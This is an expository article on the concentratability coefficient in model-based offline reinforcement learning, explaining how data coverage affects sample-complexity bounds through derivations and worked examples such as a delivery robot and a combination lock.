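# Concentratability in Model-Based Batch Reinforcement Learning

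## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset by fitting a model

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Each action a program takes changes the situation and brings some reward, and the aim is to find a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. Many of the field's best-known successes came from programs that could experiment repeatedly in a game or a simulator. In batch reinforcement learning, also known as offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot experiment. It must learn its rule only from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, such as treatment records from a hospital or driving logs from a fleet of cars.

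A natural way to learn a policy from a fixed dataset is to fit a model of the environment to the data and then plan in that model. The amount of data needed depends heavily on which states and actions it covers, and the concentratability coefficient C measures this coverage.

### States, actions, policies and occupancy

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P and a reward function r. When the learner takes action a in state s, it receives the reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. In a medical problem, the state might be a patient's condition and the action a choice of drug.

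The theory commonly assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner knows the reward function in advance, so only the transition probabilities are unknown. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) make both assumptions in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* and remark that unknown rewards add only moderate technical difficulty.

A policy π gives, for each state, a probability distribution over actions. Its value is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

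V^π = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for half as much as one now. Since no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon, which is 100 here. The other common convention drops the discount and ends every episode after a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, so the value is a sum of H rewards. Results translate fairly directly between the two conventions, with 1/(1−γ) replacing H.

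A policy also determines where the learner spends its time. The occupancy d^π records this as a probability distribution over state-action pairs:

d^π(s, a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The probability on the right is for running π in the true environment, and the factor 1−γ makes d^π sum to one. In the finite-horizon setting there is one occupancy per time step, which is the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at that step. In the discounted setting, V^π is the average reward under d^π, multiplied by 1/(1−γ). So a policy's value depends on the environment only through the state-action pairs that the policy visits.

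### The dataset

The learner has a fixed dataset of n transitions (s, a, r, s′). Each pair (s, a) is drawn independently from a data distribution μ over state-action pairs, and s′ is then drawn from the true P(· | s, a). The learner cannot choose μ or collect more transitions, and it may not know μ.

Real logs rarely consist of independent draws, because they record whole trajectories in which each state follows from the one before. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) notes that data drawn from a fixed μ, unlike data from running a policy, can include states that the preceding records never lead to. Chen and Jiang, Uehara and Sun, and most other theorists in this area assume independent draws, mainly because this simplifies the proofs.

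The requirement that s′ follow the true transition function given (s, a) is a real restriction. The lecture notes RL Theory contain an example where it fails. Action 0 gives reward 1 with probability 0.9, and action 1 gives reward 1 with probability 0.1. A hidden variable determines the outcome, and the person who collected the data could see it and always picked the winning action. Every record in the log therefore has reward 1, so no amount of this data can show that action 0 has nine times the expected reward of action 1. The theory of coverage avoids this problem by assuming that the log contains everything the logged decisions depended on, and concerns how well the data are spread.

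### Fit, plan, run

In the model-based procedure, the designer first chooses a model class 𝓜, a set of candidate transition functions. 𝓜 can contain every possible transition function if the MDP is small, but for a large MDP the designer has to restrict it, for instance to the equations of motion of a robot arm with unknown mass and friction, or to the functions that a given neural network can represent.

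Next the learner picks the candidate under which the observed next states are most probable. This is maximum likelihood:

M̂ = the M in 𝓜 that maximizes Σᵢ ln M(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

If 𝓜 contains every transition function, the fitted model is a table of frequencies. The estimated probability of reaching s′ from (s, a) is the number of times that (s, a, s′) occurs in the data divided by the number of times that (s, a) occurs. For a pair that never occurs, the estimate is usually set to a uniform distribution over states, only so that every pair has one.

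With plenty of data, maximum likelihood minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the true next-state distribution and the modeled one. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) builds on this fact. If the divergence averages κ over state-action pairs drawn from μ, then the absolute differences between true and modeled probabilities, summed over next states, average at most √(2κ) over pairs drawn from μ.

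Then comes planning. The learner treats M̂ as if it were the true environment and computes the best policy for it, which is certainty-equivalent planning. The phrase comes from control engineering, where in certain linear problems with Gaussian noise a controller that ignores the uncertainty in its own estimates really is optimal. Value iteration is the textbook method. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward available after taking a in s, and repeatedly replaces it by

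r(s, a) + γ Σ M̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. Each sweep shrinks the largest error in Q by at least a factor of γ, so at γ = 0.99 fewer than 700 sweeps cut it a thousandfold. None of this uses new data, and for that reason the theory usually treats planning as free: Nair and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *PAC Bounds for Imitation and Model-based Batch Learning*, hand it to an oracle that returns an optimal policy for any model.

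Finally, the learner runs the resulting policy π̂ in the true environment, where its value is measured. According to Ross and Bagnell, control engineers in practice test the controller, collect more data where it did badly, refit the model and try again. In the batch setting, the learner cannot collect more data, so it gets only one attempt.

Two other families of methods learn from the same records without a model. Value-based methods estimate Q directly. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) uses fitted Q-iteration as the representative of this family. The learner starts with any function f₀ from a class of candidate value functions, fits a new function to the targets r + γ max f₀(s′, a′) by least squares, and repeats with the new function in place of f₀. Imitation learning trains a classifier to predict the logged action from the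 logged state, and does not need the rewards. If the classifier departs from a deterministic expert on a fraction ε of the expert's steps, it loses at most L²ε in value over an episode of L steps. But imitation gives no systematic way to outperform the policy that generated the log. A model can also be used for other purposes, such as finding the best policy under a different reward function.

### Realizability and sample complexity

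Realizability is the assumption that the true transition function belongs to 𝓜. Without it, the fitted model keeps some error however large n becomes. The guarantees in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* depend on realizability. Uehara and Sun (2021) acknowledge there that this is usually considered a stronger assumption than its value-based counterpart, which only requires the class to contain the optimal value function. A transition function determines the optimal value function, but many different transition functions can share the same one.

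The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of transitions needed to return, with probability at least 1−δ, a policy whose value is within ε of a target, usually the value of the optimal policy. An upper bound of n means that some algorithm succeeds with n transitions on every problem in a given family. A lower bound of n means that, with fewer than n transitions, every algorithm fails on at least one problem in the family.

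The size of 𝓜 enters these bounds as ln|𝓜|, the logarithm of the number of candidates. To see why, take one wrong candidate whose predictions differ noticeably from the truth on typical draws from μ. By luck the data might still make it look at least as likely as the truth, but the chance of that shrinks like e^(−cn), where c grows with the average difference. With |𝓜| candidates, the chance that any of the bad ones gets through is at most |𝓜|e^(−cn). Setting this equal to δ gives

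n = ln(|𝓜|/δ) / c

The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so it grows slowly as the class gets larger. A grid of 1,000 possible masses and 1,000 possible friction values for the robot arm contains a million models, and ln|𝓜| is about 14. Doubling the number of models adds about 0.7. For infinite classes, other complexity measures play the same role as ln|𝓜|.

The constant c is a bigger concern than the logarithm because it measures how much a candidate model disagrees with the truth under μ. If a wrong candidate agrees with the truth wherever μ puts any probability, then c = 0 and no amount of data will eliminate that candidate.

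### Why an accurate fit can give a bad policy

If the fitted model were accurate everywhere, planning in it would be safe. RL Theory proves a bound of this kind. With known rewards, the best policy for the fitted model falls short of the true optimum by at most

2γ/(1−γ)² · max |Σ (P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) V*(s′)|

where V* is the optimal value function, the sum runs over next states and the maximum over all state-action pairs. At γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 180. So the error must be small, and it must be small at the worst pair in the whole environment. Maximum likelihood delivers something weaker, a small error on average over μ. Pairs that μ rarely produces barely enter that average.

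A small example shows what can happen in between. A delivery robot starts in a lobby. The main corridor always takes it to the main dock, where it earns 0.85. Each of 50 side doors takes it to an express dock with probability 0.3, where it earns 1, and otherwise to a yard, where it earns nothing. A side door is therefore worth 0.3 on average, so the corridor is the right choice. The log has 10,000 trips out of the lobby, with 9,900 through the corridor and two through each side door.

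The learner fits a table that estimates each door's success probability as the fraction of its recorded trips that reached the express dock. For any one door, there is a 9 percent chance that both trips reached the dock, which makes the estimate 1. With 50 doors, the chance that this happened to at least one of them is about 99 percent. When it does, the planner sends the robot through such a door, and the robot earns 0.3 per trip on average instead of the 0.85 it could have earned.

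Yet the model is very accurate by the usual standard. The absolute difference between true and fitted probabilities, summed over next states, can range from 0 to 2, and it averages about 0.006 over the logged trips. Testing the model on fresh trips from the same μ would reveal almost no error, since 99 percent of them go down the corridor, where the model is exactly right.

More data helps here, but slowly. With ten trips per door, the chance of a mistake falls below 1 percent, but at the same proportions that takes 50,000 trips, 49,500 of them down a corridor the log already covered well. If the extra data includes no more samples of the rare action, it may not help at all. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions, whose mean rewards are 1 and 0, both with unit-variance Gaussian noise. The log contains the bad action exactly once. Picking the action with the higher observed average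 then loses at least 0.075 in expected reward, however many times the log contains the good action.

Errors in the fitted model do damage through the maximization in the planning step. When the model underestimates an action's value, the planner tends to avoid that action, which does no harm if another action was better anyway. But the planner is drawn to actions whose value the model overestimates, and the more poorly sampled actions there are, the more likely it is to choose one of these. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning models from human preferences, describes this as the main form that distribution shift takes in model-based batch methods. The problem gets worse over longer horizons, because one bad step can lead the learner to a region where the dataset has no records. Ross and Bagnell illustrate this with a simulated helicopter, whose model fits well near the demonstrated flight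 path and badly where the learned controller actually flies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem formally. Two transition models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that π is strictly better than π′ under one model and strictly worse under the other. The paper proves that if policies may change their behavior from one time step to the next, any two models that do not rank all policies identically are exploitable, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. Nearly any imperfect model therefore ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. This may matter little in practice, because the pair may consist of two policies that no planner would ever return, or the difference between them may be tiny.

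The relevant error for the batch learner is the model's error at the state-action pairs that π̂ visits, weighted by π̂'s occupancy in the true environment. The learner cannot check in advance whether μ covers those pairs well, because π̂ depends on the data and on the errors in the fitted model. A guarantee for certainty-equivalent planning must therefore allow for every policy that planning might produce.

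## What the concentratability coefficient measures

Certainty-equivalent planning can return almost any policy, so the standard way to measure coverage is to compare the data distribution μ with everything that any policy could produce. Chen and Jiang call a distribution ν over state-action pairs admissible if there are a time step h and a policy π for which

ν(s, a) = Pr(sₕ = s, aₕ = a)

when π runs in the true environment from its usual starting states. The policy may choose actions at random, and it may follow a different rule at each step. The concentratability coefficient C is the smallest number such that

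ν(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C

for every admissible ν and every pair (s, a), where 0/0 counts as 0. Many authors write "concentrability" for the same thing.

A bound on this ratio lets the theorist carry an average over from the data to any policy. If a model's error at each pair is a nonnegative number e(s, a), then

Σ ν(s, a) e(s, a) ≤ C · Σ μ(s, a) e(s, a)

so an error that averages 0.001 over the data averages at most 0.001 · C at any step of any policy.

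### Small, large and infinite values

If C = 100 and some policy has a 10 percent chance of being at a certain state-action pair at its fifth step, then μ gives that pair a probability of at least 0.001. A dataset of 10,000 transitions therefore contains the pair at least 10 times on average. If some policy is certain to be there at that step, the average is at least 100.

The best value any coefficient of this kind can take is 1, as *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes. With C = 1, no admissible ν exceeds μ anywhere, and since both sum to one, every ν equals μ. For Chen and Jiang's C, this can happen only if there is a single action. A policy that always takes action a puts all its probability on state-action pairs containing a, so μ must give those pairs at least 1/C in total. This holds for every action, and the shares cannot add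 up to more than one, so C is at least the number of actions. For a doctor choosing between two drugs, C is at least 2 however good the data are.

C = ∞ means that some policy can reach a state-action pair that μ never produces. If a hospital never gives a certain drug to children, its records have C = ∞ for any learner that could prescribe the drug to a child. One such pair makes C infinite, even if policies rarely reach it.

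The delivery robot's log, with its 9,900 trips down the corridor, lies in between. If μ has the same proportions as the log, each side door has probability 0.0002, while a policy can take one of them every time. C is therefore at least 1/0.0002 = 5,000.

### The coefficient for a single policy

The single-policy coefficient compares μ with the occupancy of one named policy:

C_π = max d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

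where the maximum runs over all pairs. If the robot always takes the corridor, the ratio in the lobby is 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

C_π never exceeds C. Write νₜ for the distribution over pairs that π produces at step t. Each νₜ is admissible, so νₜ ≤ Cμ at every pair, and therefore

d^π = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ νₜ ≤ (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Cμ = Cμ

because the weights (1−γ)γᵗ sum to one. For episodes of fixed length H, let d^π be the plain average of the H per-step distributions. The same argument goes through with weights of 1/H.

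There is no bound in the other direction. In *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, Scherrer (2014) ranked the coefficients that appear in guarantees for a family of planning algorithms. One coefficient ranks above another if it is finite whenever the other is, and also in some cases where the other is infinite. The single-policy coefficient of the optimal policy ranked highest. Scherrer also points out that in any environment, some data distribution makes this coefficient finite, which is not true of the other coefficients. The simplest such distribution is the optimal policy's occupancy.

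A finite C_π for the policy one hopes to match is close to a minimal requirement. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) concludes that if this coefficient is infinite, the learner cannot reliably improve its policy without further assumptions.

### A combination lock under three datasets

A combination lock shows how much the two coefficients can differ. It has 20 positions, s₁ to s₂₀, with two actions in each. One action advances to the next position, and the other leads to a dead state, where the learner stays until the episode ends after 20 steps. The correct action in s₂₀ opens the lock and gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. Counting the dead state, there are 21 states and 42 state-action pairs. Chen and Jiang cite the combination lock as a problem that is hard to explore, where simple random exploration usually fails.

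The table gives both coefficients for a lock with H steps and A actions per step, along with their values at H = 20 and A = 2. C_π is the coefficient for the policy that opens the lock.

| Data distribution μ | C | C_π of the solving policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all state-action pairs | (H+1)A = 42 | (H+1)A/H = 2.1 |
| Log of a uniformly random policy | H·A^H ≈ 21 million | A^H ≈ 1 million |
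| Log of the solving policy | ∞ | 1 |

Under uniform data, each of the 42 state-action pairs has probability 1/42. Some policy reaches any given pair with certainty at some step, including the pairs at the dead state, so C = 42. The solving policy spends one of its 20 steps at each pair it visits, so C_π = 42/20 = 2.1. The two differ because C uses the probability of being at a pair at a single step, which is 1 when the solving policy visits it, while C_π uses the share of the whole episode spent there. No data distribution gives a C below 42, because each of the 42 pairs needs probability at least 1/C and the probabilities sum to 1. The lock's coverability, the smallest C that any μ achieves, is therefore 42.

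A random policy survives each step with probability one half, so it makes all 20 right choices in one episode out of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Only one record in 20 comes from the last step, so the final winning move makes up one record in 20,971,520, and C is 20,971,520. The solving policy spends a twentieth of its time on that move, so C_π is 20 times smaller, at 1,048,576. Because 90 percent of the random policy's records come from the dead state, the dataset must be very large before it contains much information about the far end of the lock.

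The solving policy's log has C_π = 1 by construction. The log contains no wrong actions and no records from the dead state, so C = ∞.

### Uniform data in a large state space

The calculation for uniform data extends to any finite environment. Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. If μ is uniform, each pair has probability 1/(|S||A|), and since no admissible probability exceeds 1,

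C ≤ |S||A|.

Uniform data are also the cautious choice when nothing is known about the dynamics. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) models this choice as a game. One player picks μ, and the other picks any target distribution, reachable or not, to maximize the average squared ratio. The second player's best reply is to put all the probability on the pair that μ covers least, so the first player does best by making μ uniform.

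The bound helps little when the state space is huge. Suppose a patient's state consists of 30 yes-or-no findings and a doctor chooses among ten treatments. There are about 1.07 billion states, so |S||A| is about 10.7 billion. The designer chose a restricted model class so that the learner would not need data on every state-treatment pair, but a coefficient of this size makes the bound depend on the number of pairs again. Chen and Jiang also note that in challenging problems |S||A| can be too large for the guarantee to be meaningful.

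The true C may be much lower than the bound, depending on how much a policy can control which states it reaches. If patients start in a uniformly random state and every treatment moves them to another uniformly random state, no policy can make one state more likely than another, and C is 10, the number of treatments. In the lock, a policy can control the state completely, and C equals the bound, |S||A|.

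*The Impact of Data Distribution* notes in a footnote that it may also be impossible to collect uniform data by running policies. It is impossible in the lock, because s₂ would have to appear as often as s₁, but half of the records from s₁ would contain the wrong action, and those episodes never reach s₂. Collecting uniform data there would require a simulator that can start the learner in any position.

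### Older and stricter definitions

The coefficient comes from work on planning with approximate value functions. The classical guarantees for such planning, like the one for a fitted model, depended on the largest error anywhere, which regression does not control. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, derived guarantees from averages of squared errors, and this required some measure of how much of the error a policy could run into. Munos compared single transitions with a distribution μ over states:

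C(μ) = max P(s′ | s, a) / μ(s′)

where the maximum runs over s, a and s′. This is the one-step coefficient. It is small when the environment is noisy, because then no action leads to any one state with high probability.

Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, added a less demanding version. Start from a distribution ρ over states, follow any sequence of m policies, one per step, and let c(m) be the largest ratio of the resulting state distribution to μ. Then average over m, with weights that fall off as the discount factor does:

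C₁ = (1−γ) Σ γᵐ c(m), summing from m = 0 with c(0) = 1

C₂ = (1−γ)² Σ m γ^(m−1) c(m), summing from m = 1

Both sets of weights sum to one. C₁ appears in the bound based on the final value function's error, and C₂ appears in the bound for value iteration with a new error at each sweep. C₂ puts more weight on distant steps. At γ = 0.99, the weighted average of m is 199 for C₂ and 99 for C₁.

Munos proves that the one-step coefficient C(μ) is at least as large as the averaged coefficients. Whatever the earlier steps were, the last step is a single transition, so the state distribution after m ≥ 1 steps is a mixture of next-state distributions P(· | s, a). Each of these is at most C(μ) · μ, so their mixture is too. Hence c(m) ≤ C(μ) for every m ≥ 1, and the averages of c(m) cannot exceed C(μ) either.

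C(μ) can be N times as large as C₁ and C₂, where N is the number of states. If μ is uniform, a single deterministic transition makes C(μ) = N. Suppose every policy permutes the states, so that each state has one successor and one predecessor. A learner that starts from the uniform distribution then stays uniformly distributed, so C₁ = C₂ = 1, although C(μ) = N.

Munos's other example is a walk along a line of N states, where the learner tries to move left or right, succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. C(μ) is again N, because the state at each end leads back to itself with certainty. But if the learner starts from a uniformly random state, its probability of being at one end takes time to build up, and Munos shows that c(m) ≤ 1 + 0.9m. At γ = 0.99 this gives C₁ ≤ 90.1 and C₂ ≤ 180.1 for any N.

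Chen and Jiang's C compares distributions after several steps, as c(m) does, but it takes the maximum over all steps instead of a discounted average, and it includes actions as well as states. On Munos's line with uniform μ, a policy that always moves left ends up in the leftmost state with probability close to 1, so C = 2N with two actions. A state-action pair that policies can reach only after a thousand steps counts in full toward C, even though at γ = 0.99 a reward that late is discounted to less than a ten-thousandth of its value. Chen and Jiang credit the original definition to Munos's 2003 paper and say that they chose a much simplified version because the refinements hardly affect their argument.

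*Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) extends both conditions to continuous state spaces by replacing probabilities with probability densities. In these spaces, the one-step condition rules out any system that is even partly deterministic. If a push moves a cart by exactly one meter, the next state is a single point, and a smooth μ gives a single point zero probability. The averaged condition allows such systems, as long as the spread of starting positions keeps later positions spread out too.

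Some analyses still need the strict condition. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) studies an algorithm that groups state-action pairs, and its errors spread according to the dynamics of the grouped model instead of those of the true environment. Bounding ratios that involve only distributions in the true environment therefore doesn't control these errors. A bound on every true transition still applies to the grouped model, because the grouped model's transitions are averages of true ones.

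*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) replaced the largest ratio with the average of the squared ratio over μ. The ratio w = ν/μ has an average of 1 over μ, so the average of w² is at most the maximum of w, and usually less. For the lock's random log and the solving policy's occupancy, w is 2ʰ at position h. The maximum is 1,048,576, and the average of w² is about 105,000. The average is about a tenth of the maximum, but it still nearly doubles with each step added to the lock.

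Averaging over time before taking the ratio can reduce the coefficient further. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q∗ Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use the occupancy of each policy that the algorithm could return and take the worst case over those policies. Their example is a long chain of states with only one action. The data come from the only possible policy, so there is no distribution shift and the occupancy-based coefficient is 1. But the state at step t makes up only a share (1−γ)γᵗ of the data, while the policy reaches it at step t with probability 1. Every per-step ratio is therefore at least 1/(1−γ), and so is any weighted average of them. At γ = 0.99, a per-step coefficient is at least 100.

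The single-policy coefficient is older than any of these. *Conservative policy iteration*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, had a guarantee that involved only the mismatch between the algorithm's input distribution and the optimal policy's visits. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) argues that this constant is better than all the later ones, and adds that an expert might be able to supply a suitable distribution. But as Xie and Jiang explain, algorithms of this type usually need to run their current policy in the environment, which a batch learner cannot do.

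### What C leaves out

C does not depend on the rewards. Deleting every record of one of the two actions in the dead state from the lock's uniform dataset raises C from 42 to infinity, even though no action in that state can lead to reward. The single-policy coefficient of the optimal policy is less sensitive to such deletions because the rewards determine which policy is optimal, but it also gives equal weight to state-action pairs where a mistake loses a lot of reward and pairs where it loses none.

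C also doesn't account for what data on one pair implies about another. Suppose the designer of the lock's model class knows that the right action is the same in every position. The class then contains two models, and one record from s₁ identifies the true one, even if the log has no data from the other 19 positions and C = ∞. More realistically, recordings over half of the robot arm's range of motion may be enough to estimate its unknown mass and friction. Chen and Jiang observe that even the most complicated version of the coefficient depends on the environment and not on the learner's function class, and they suggest including the class in the definition.

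C also does not depend on the number of samples. Ten draws from the uniform distribution over the lock's 42 pairs leave at least 32 pairs unseen, and seeing all of them takes about 180 draws on average, but C is 42 however many draws are made. The learner generally cannot compute C from its dataset either, because C depends on how often each possible policy would visit each pair in the true environment. If a pair is missing from 10,000 records, its probability under μ may be one in a million, in which case C may be finite, or zero, in which case C is infinite if any policy can reach the pair.

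## How the coefficient enters the sample-complexity bound

If C is finite, a model's average error under any policy is at most C times its average error over the data. A sample-complexity bound also requires limiting the reward a planner loses in terms of the model's prediction error, and limiting the prediction error of a model fitted to n transitions.

We write e(s, a) for the total variation distance between the fitted next-state distribution M̂(· | s, a) and the true one P(· | s, a), which is half the sum of their absolute differences over next states. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states.

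### From prediction errors to lost value

The simulation lemma compares the value of one policy in two environments that differ in their transitions. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 paper on exploration.

Let V^π be the policy's value in the true environment and V̂^π its value in the fitted model. Imagine a series of hybrid runs, in which run t takes its first t transitions from the true environment and all later ones from the model. Run 0 has value V̂^π, and the value approaches V^π as t grows. Runs t and t+1 differ in a single transition, the one out of step t. Up to that point both follow the true environment, so (s, a) has its true distribution, and after it both follow the model, so landing in s′ is worth V̂^π(s′). Adding up these differences with their discounts gives

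V̂^π − V^π = γ/(1−γ) · E[ Σ (M̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) V̂^π(s′) ]

where the sum runs over next states and the expectation is over pairs drawn from d^π, the policy's occupancy in the true environment. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states the lemma in this exact form. Since V̂^π lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), misplacing a share e of the probability changes the expected value of the next state by at most e/(1−γ). Therefore

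|V̂^π − V^π| ≤ γ/(1−γ)² · E[e(s, a)], with (s, a) drawn from d^π.

At γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 90, so a model that misplaces 0.1 percent of the probability at the state-action pairs π visits gets the policy's value wrong by at most 0.09, where the largest possible value is 10. If the learner must also estimate the rewards, the bound gains a second term. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this term as the average reward error under d^π, multiplied by 1/(1−γ).

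This inequality can be very loose when errors are large. Lobel and Parr give an example with two states. The learner always stays in the state where it starts, earning 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second. The model wrongly includes a 5 percent chance per step of moving from the first state to the second. At γ = 0.99, the true value of the first state is 100 and the modeled value is about 16.8, so the gap is 83.2. The inequality bounds the gap at 495, almost five times the largest possible value. The exact identity gives 99 · 0.05 · 16.8, which is 83.2, so the looseness comes entirely from replacing V̂^π with its maximum of 100.

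Lobel and Parr prove a bound for models whose error e is at most some fixed level at every pair, and this example attains it exactly. If the old bound is a fraction x of the largest possible value, theirs is x/(1+x). The improvement matters little for sample complexity because a useful guarantee has a small x, and a 10 percent guarantee, for example, only tightens to 9.1 percent.

Planning involves two policies. Let π* be the optimal policy and π̂ the one that is optimal in the fitted model. Then

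V^π* − V^π̂ = (V^π* − V̂^π*) + (V̂^π* − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂)

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The loss from planning is therefore at most the sum of the simulation errors for π* and π̂.

### From the policy's occupancy to the data

Both simulation errors are averages over occupancies, but the data only provide information about averages over μ. Since d^π(s, a) ≤ C_π μ(s, a) at every pair, and C_π ≤ C, a proof can bound the average of a nonnegative error over d^π by C times its average over μ. Whether it does this before or after squaring the error changes how n depends on C.

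Squaring first works as follows. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

(E_{d^π}[e])² ≤ E_{d^π}[e²] ≤ C · E_μ[e²]

and the average error under the policy is at most √(C · E_μ[e²]). Swapping distributions on e itself gives C · E_μ[e]. Maximum likelihood limits the average of e² under μ, so to use that limit the proof then has to replace E_μ[e] by √(E_μ[e²]), which gives C · √(E_μ[e²]). The first route costs √C and the second costs C.

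The second route can lose a factor of √C. Suppose the model has error e₀ on a set of pairs with total probability 1/C under μ, and no error elsewhere. A policy that stays inside that set has average error e₀. The average of e² under μ is e₀²/C, so the first route gives √(C · e₀²/C) = e₀, which equals the policy's average error, while the second gives √C · e₀.

In the delivery robot example, each side door has probability 0.0002 in the log, so C is 5,000 for the choice in the lobby. The fitted table's error e averages about 0.0029 over the logged trips, and e² averages about 0.00105. For a robot that always takes one side door, changing from the log's distribution to the robot's gives a limit on its average error of 14.7 when applied to e and 2.3 when applied to e². Neither limit is useful, since e cannot exceed 1. Both allow for nearly all of the error being on the one door the robot takes,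 but the error is spread across 50 doors.

### The error of the maximum-likelihood model

The remaining quantity is the average of e² under μ for the fitted model. The chance that a bad candidate survives n transitions shrinks like e^(−cn), and the constant c has an exact meaning. For a candidate M, define

h²(s, a) = 1 − Σ √(M(s′ | s, a) · P(s′ | s, a))

where the sum runs over next states. This is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same next state.

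The candidate M looks at least as likely as the truth if the product of the ratios M(s′ | s, a)/P(s′ | s, a) over the n transitions is at least 1. The square root of the product is then at least 1 too. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is no larger than the expected value of that square root. The transitions are independent, so the expected value is a product of n identical factors, each equal to 1 − E_μ[h²]. Hence

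Pr(M looks at least as likely as P) ≤ (1 − E_μ[h²])ⁿ ≤ exp(−n · E_μ[h²])

and c is the average of h² under μ. Adding up these probabilities over the class shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every candidate that looks at least as likely as the truth has E_μ[h²] ≤ ln(|𝓜|/δ)/n. The maximum-likelihood model M̂ is one of these candidates, because realizability puts the truth in the class and M̂ is at least as likely as everything in the class. Since e² never exceeds 2h²,

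E_μ[e²] ≤ 2 ln(|𝓜|/δ)/n.

Uehara and Sun use this rate in their proofs, up to a constant.

### Solving for n

Putting the pieces together, with probability at least 1−δ,

V^π* − V^π̂ ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · √(2C ln(|𝓜|/δ)/n)

The leading 2 counts the two simulation errors. Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving gives

n = 8γ² · C ln(|𝓜|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴)

The sample-complexity bound is linear in the concentratability coefficient C. If the proof applies the change of distribution to the error e instead of e², C² replaces C and the rest of the bound is unchanged.

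For the robot arm's class of a million models, with δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (10 percent of the largest possible value), ln(|𝓜|/δ) is 16.8 and n is about 1.09 million times C.

| C | n, swapping on the squared error | n, swapping on the absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 million | 110 million |
| 1,000 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

These numbers of transitions certainly suffice, but a learner may succeed with far fewer, so they are more useful for comparing the factors. Going from C = 10 to C = 1,000 multiplies n by 100. The model class would have to grow from a million models to about 10⁷²⁹ to have the same effect. Halving ε multiplies n by four. Moving to γ = 0.99, with ε still at 10 percent of the largest value, multiplies n by about 120.

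The formula covers finite model classes. For a full table of transition probabilities, Uehara and Sun's bound has |S|²|A| in place of ln|𝓜|, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 states and ten actions, |S|²|A| is ten million, whereas ln|𝓜| is about 14 for the robot arm. C multiplies this larger term as well.

In general, no algorithm can do better than a linear dependence on C. Suppose the class contains just two models. In both, one action leads to a prize with probability ½. The other action leads to it with probability ½ + ε in one model and ½ − ε in the other. If this second action appears in a fraction 1/C of the records, the coefficient for a policy that always takes it is C. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε² samples of that action to tell the two models apart, and therefore on the order of C/ε² records.

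### Separate coefficients for two policies

Using C for both simulation errors hides a difference between them. Ross and Bagnell keep them apart. They call the fit-and-plan procedure Batch, and their Theorem 3.1 covers any comparison policy π′, optimal or not. With exact planning and rewards between 0 and 1, it reads

V^π′ − V^π̂ ≤ (C_π̂ + C_π′) · γ/(1−γ)² · E_μ[e]

where C_π̂ is the single-policy coefficient of the learned policy and C_π′ that of the comparison policy. If the planner is only approximate, the bound gains a term for how much better π′ does than π̂ in the model.

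The theorem doesn't assume realizability. Ross and Bagnell split E_μ[e] into the error of the best model in the class and a generalization error that typically shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of transitions. Because the coefficients multiply e rather than e², keeping the generalization part of the bound below a fixed level takes a number of transitions proportional to the square of the coefficients. The coefficients also multiply the error of the best model, which more data doesn't reduce. If both coefficients are 1,000 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires a model whose error averages below about 0.0000056 over the data.

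Ross and Bagnell regard C_π′ as unavoidable, since no method can compete with a policy that spends most of its time where the data are sparse. The designer can often keep it small, for example by including a good operator's demonstrations in the dataset. C_π̂ is the main drawback of the procedure. Nobody knows π̂ in advance, so the guarantee has to use the largest coefficient over every policy that planning might return. Ross and Bagnell expect something close to this worst case in practice, because planning tends to produce policies that visit poorly covered regions whose value the model overestimates.

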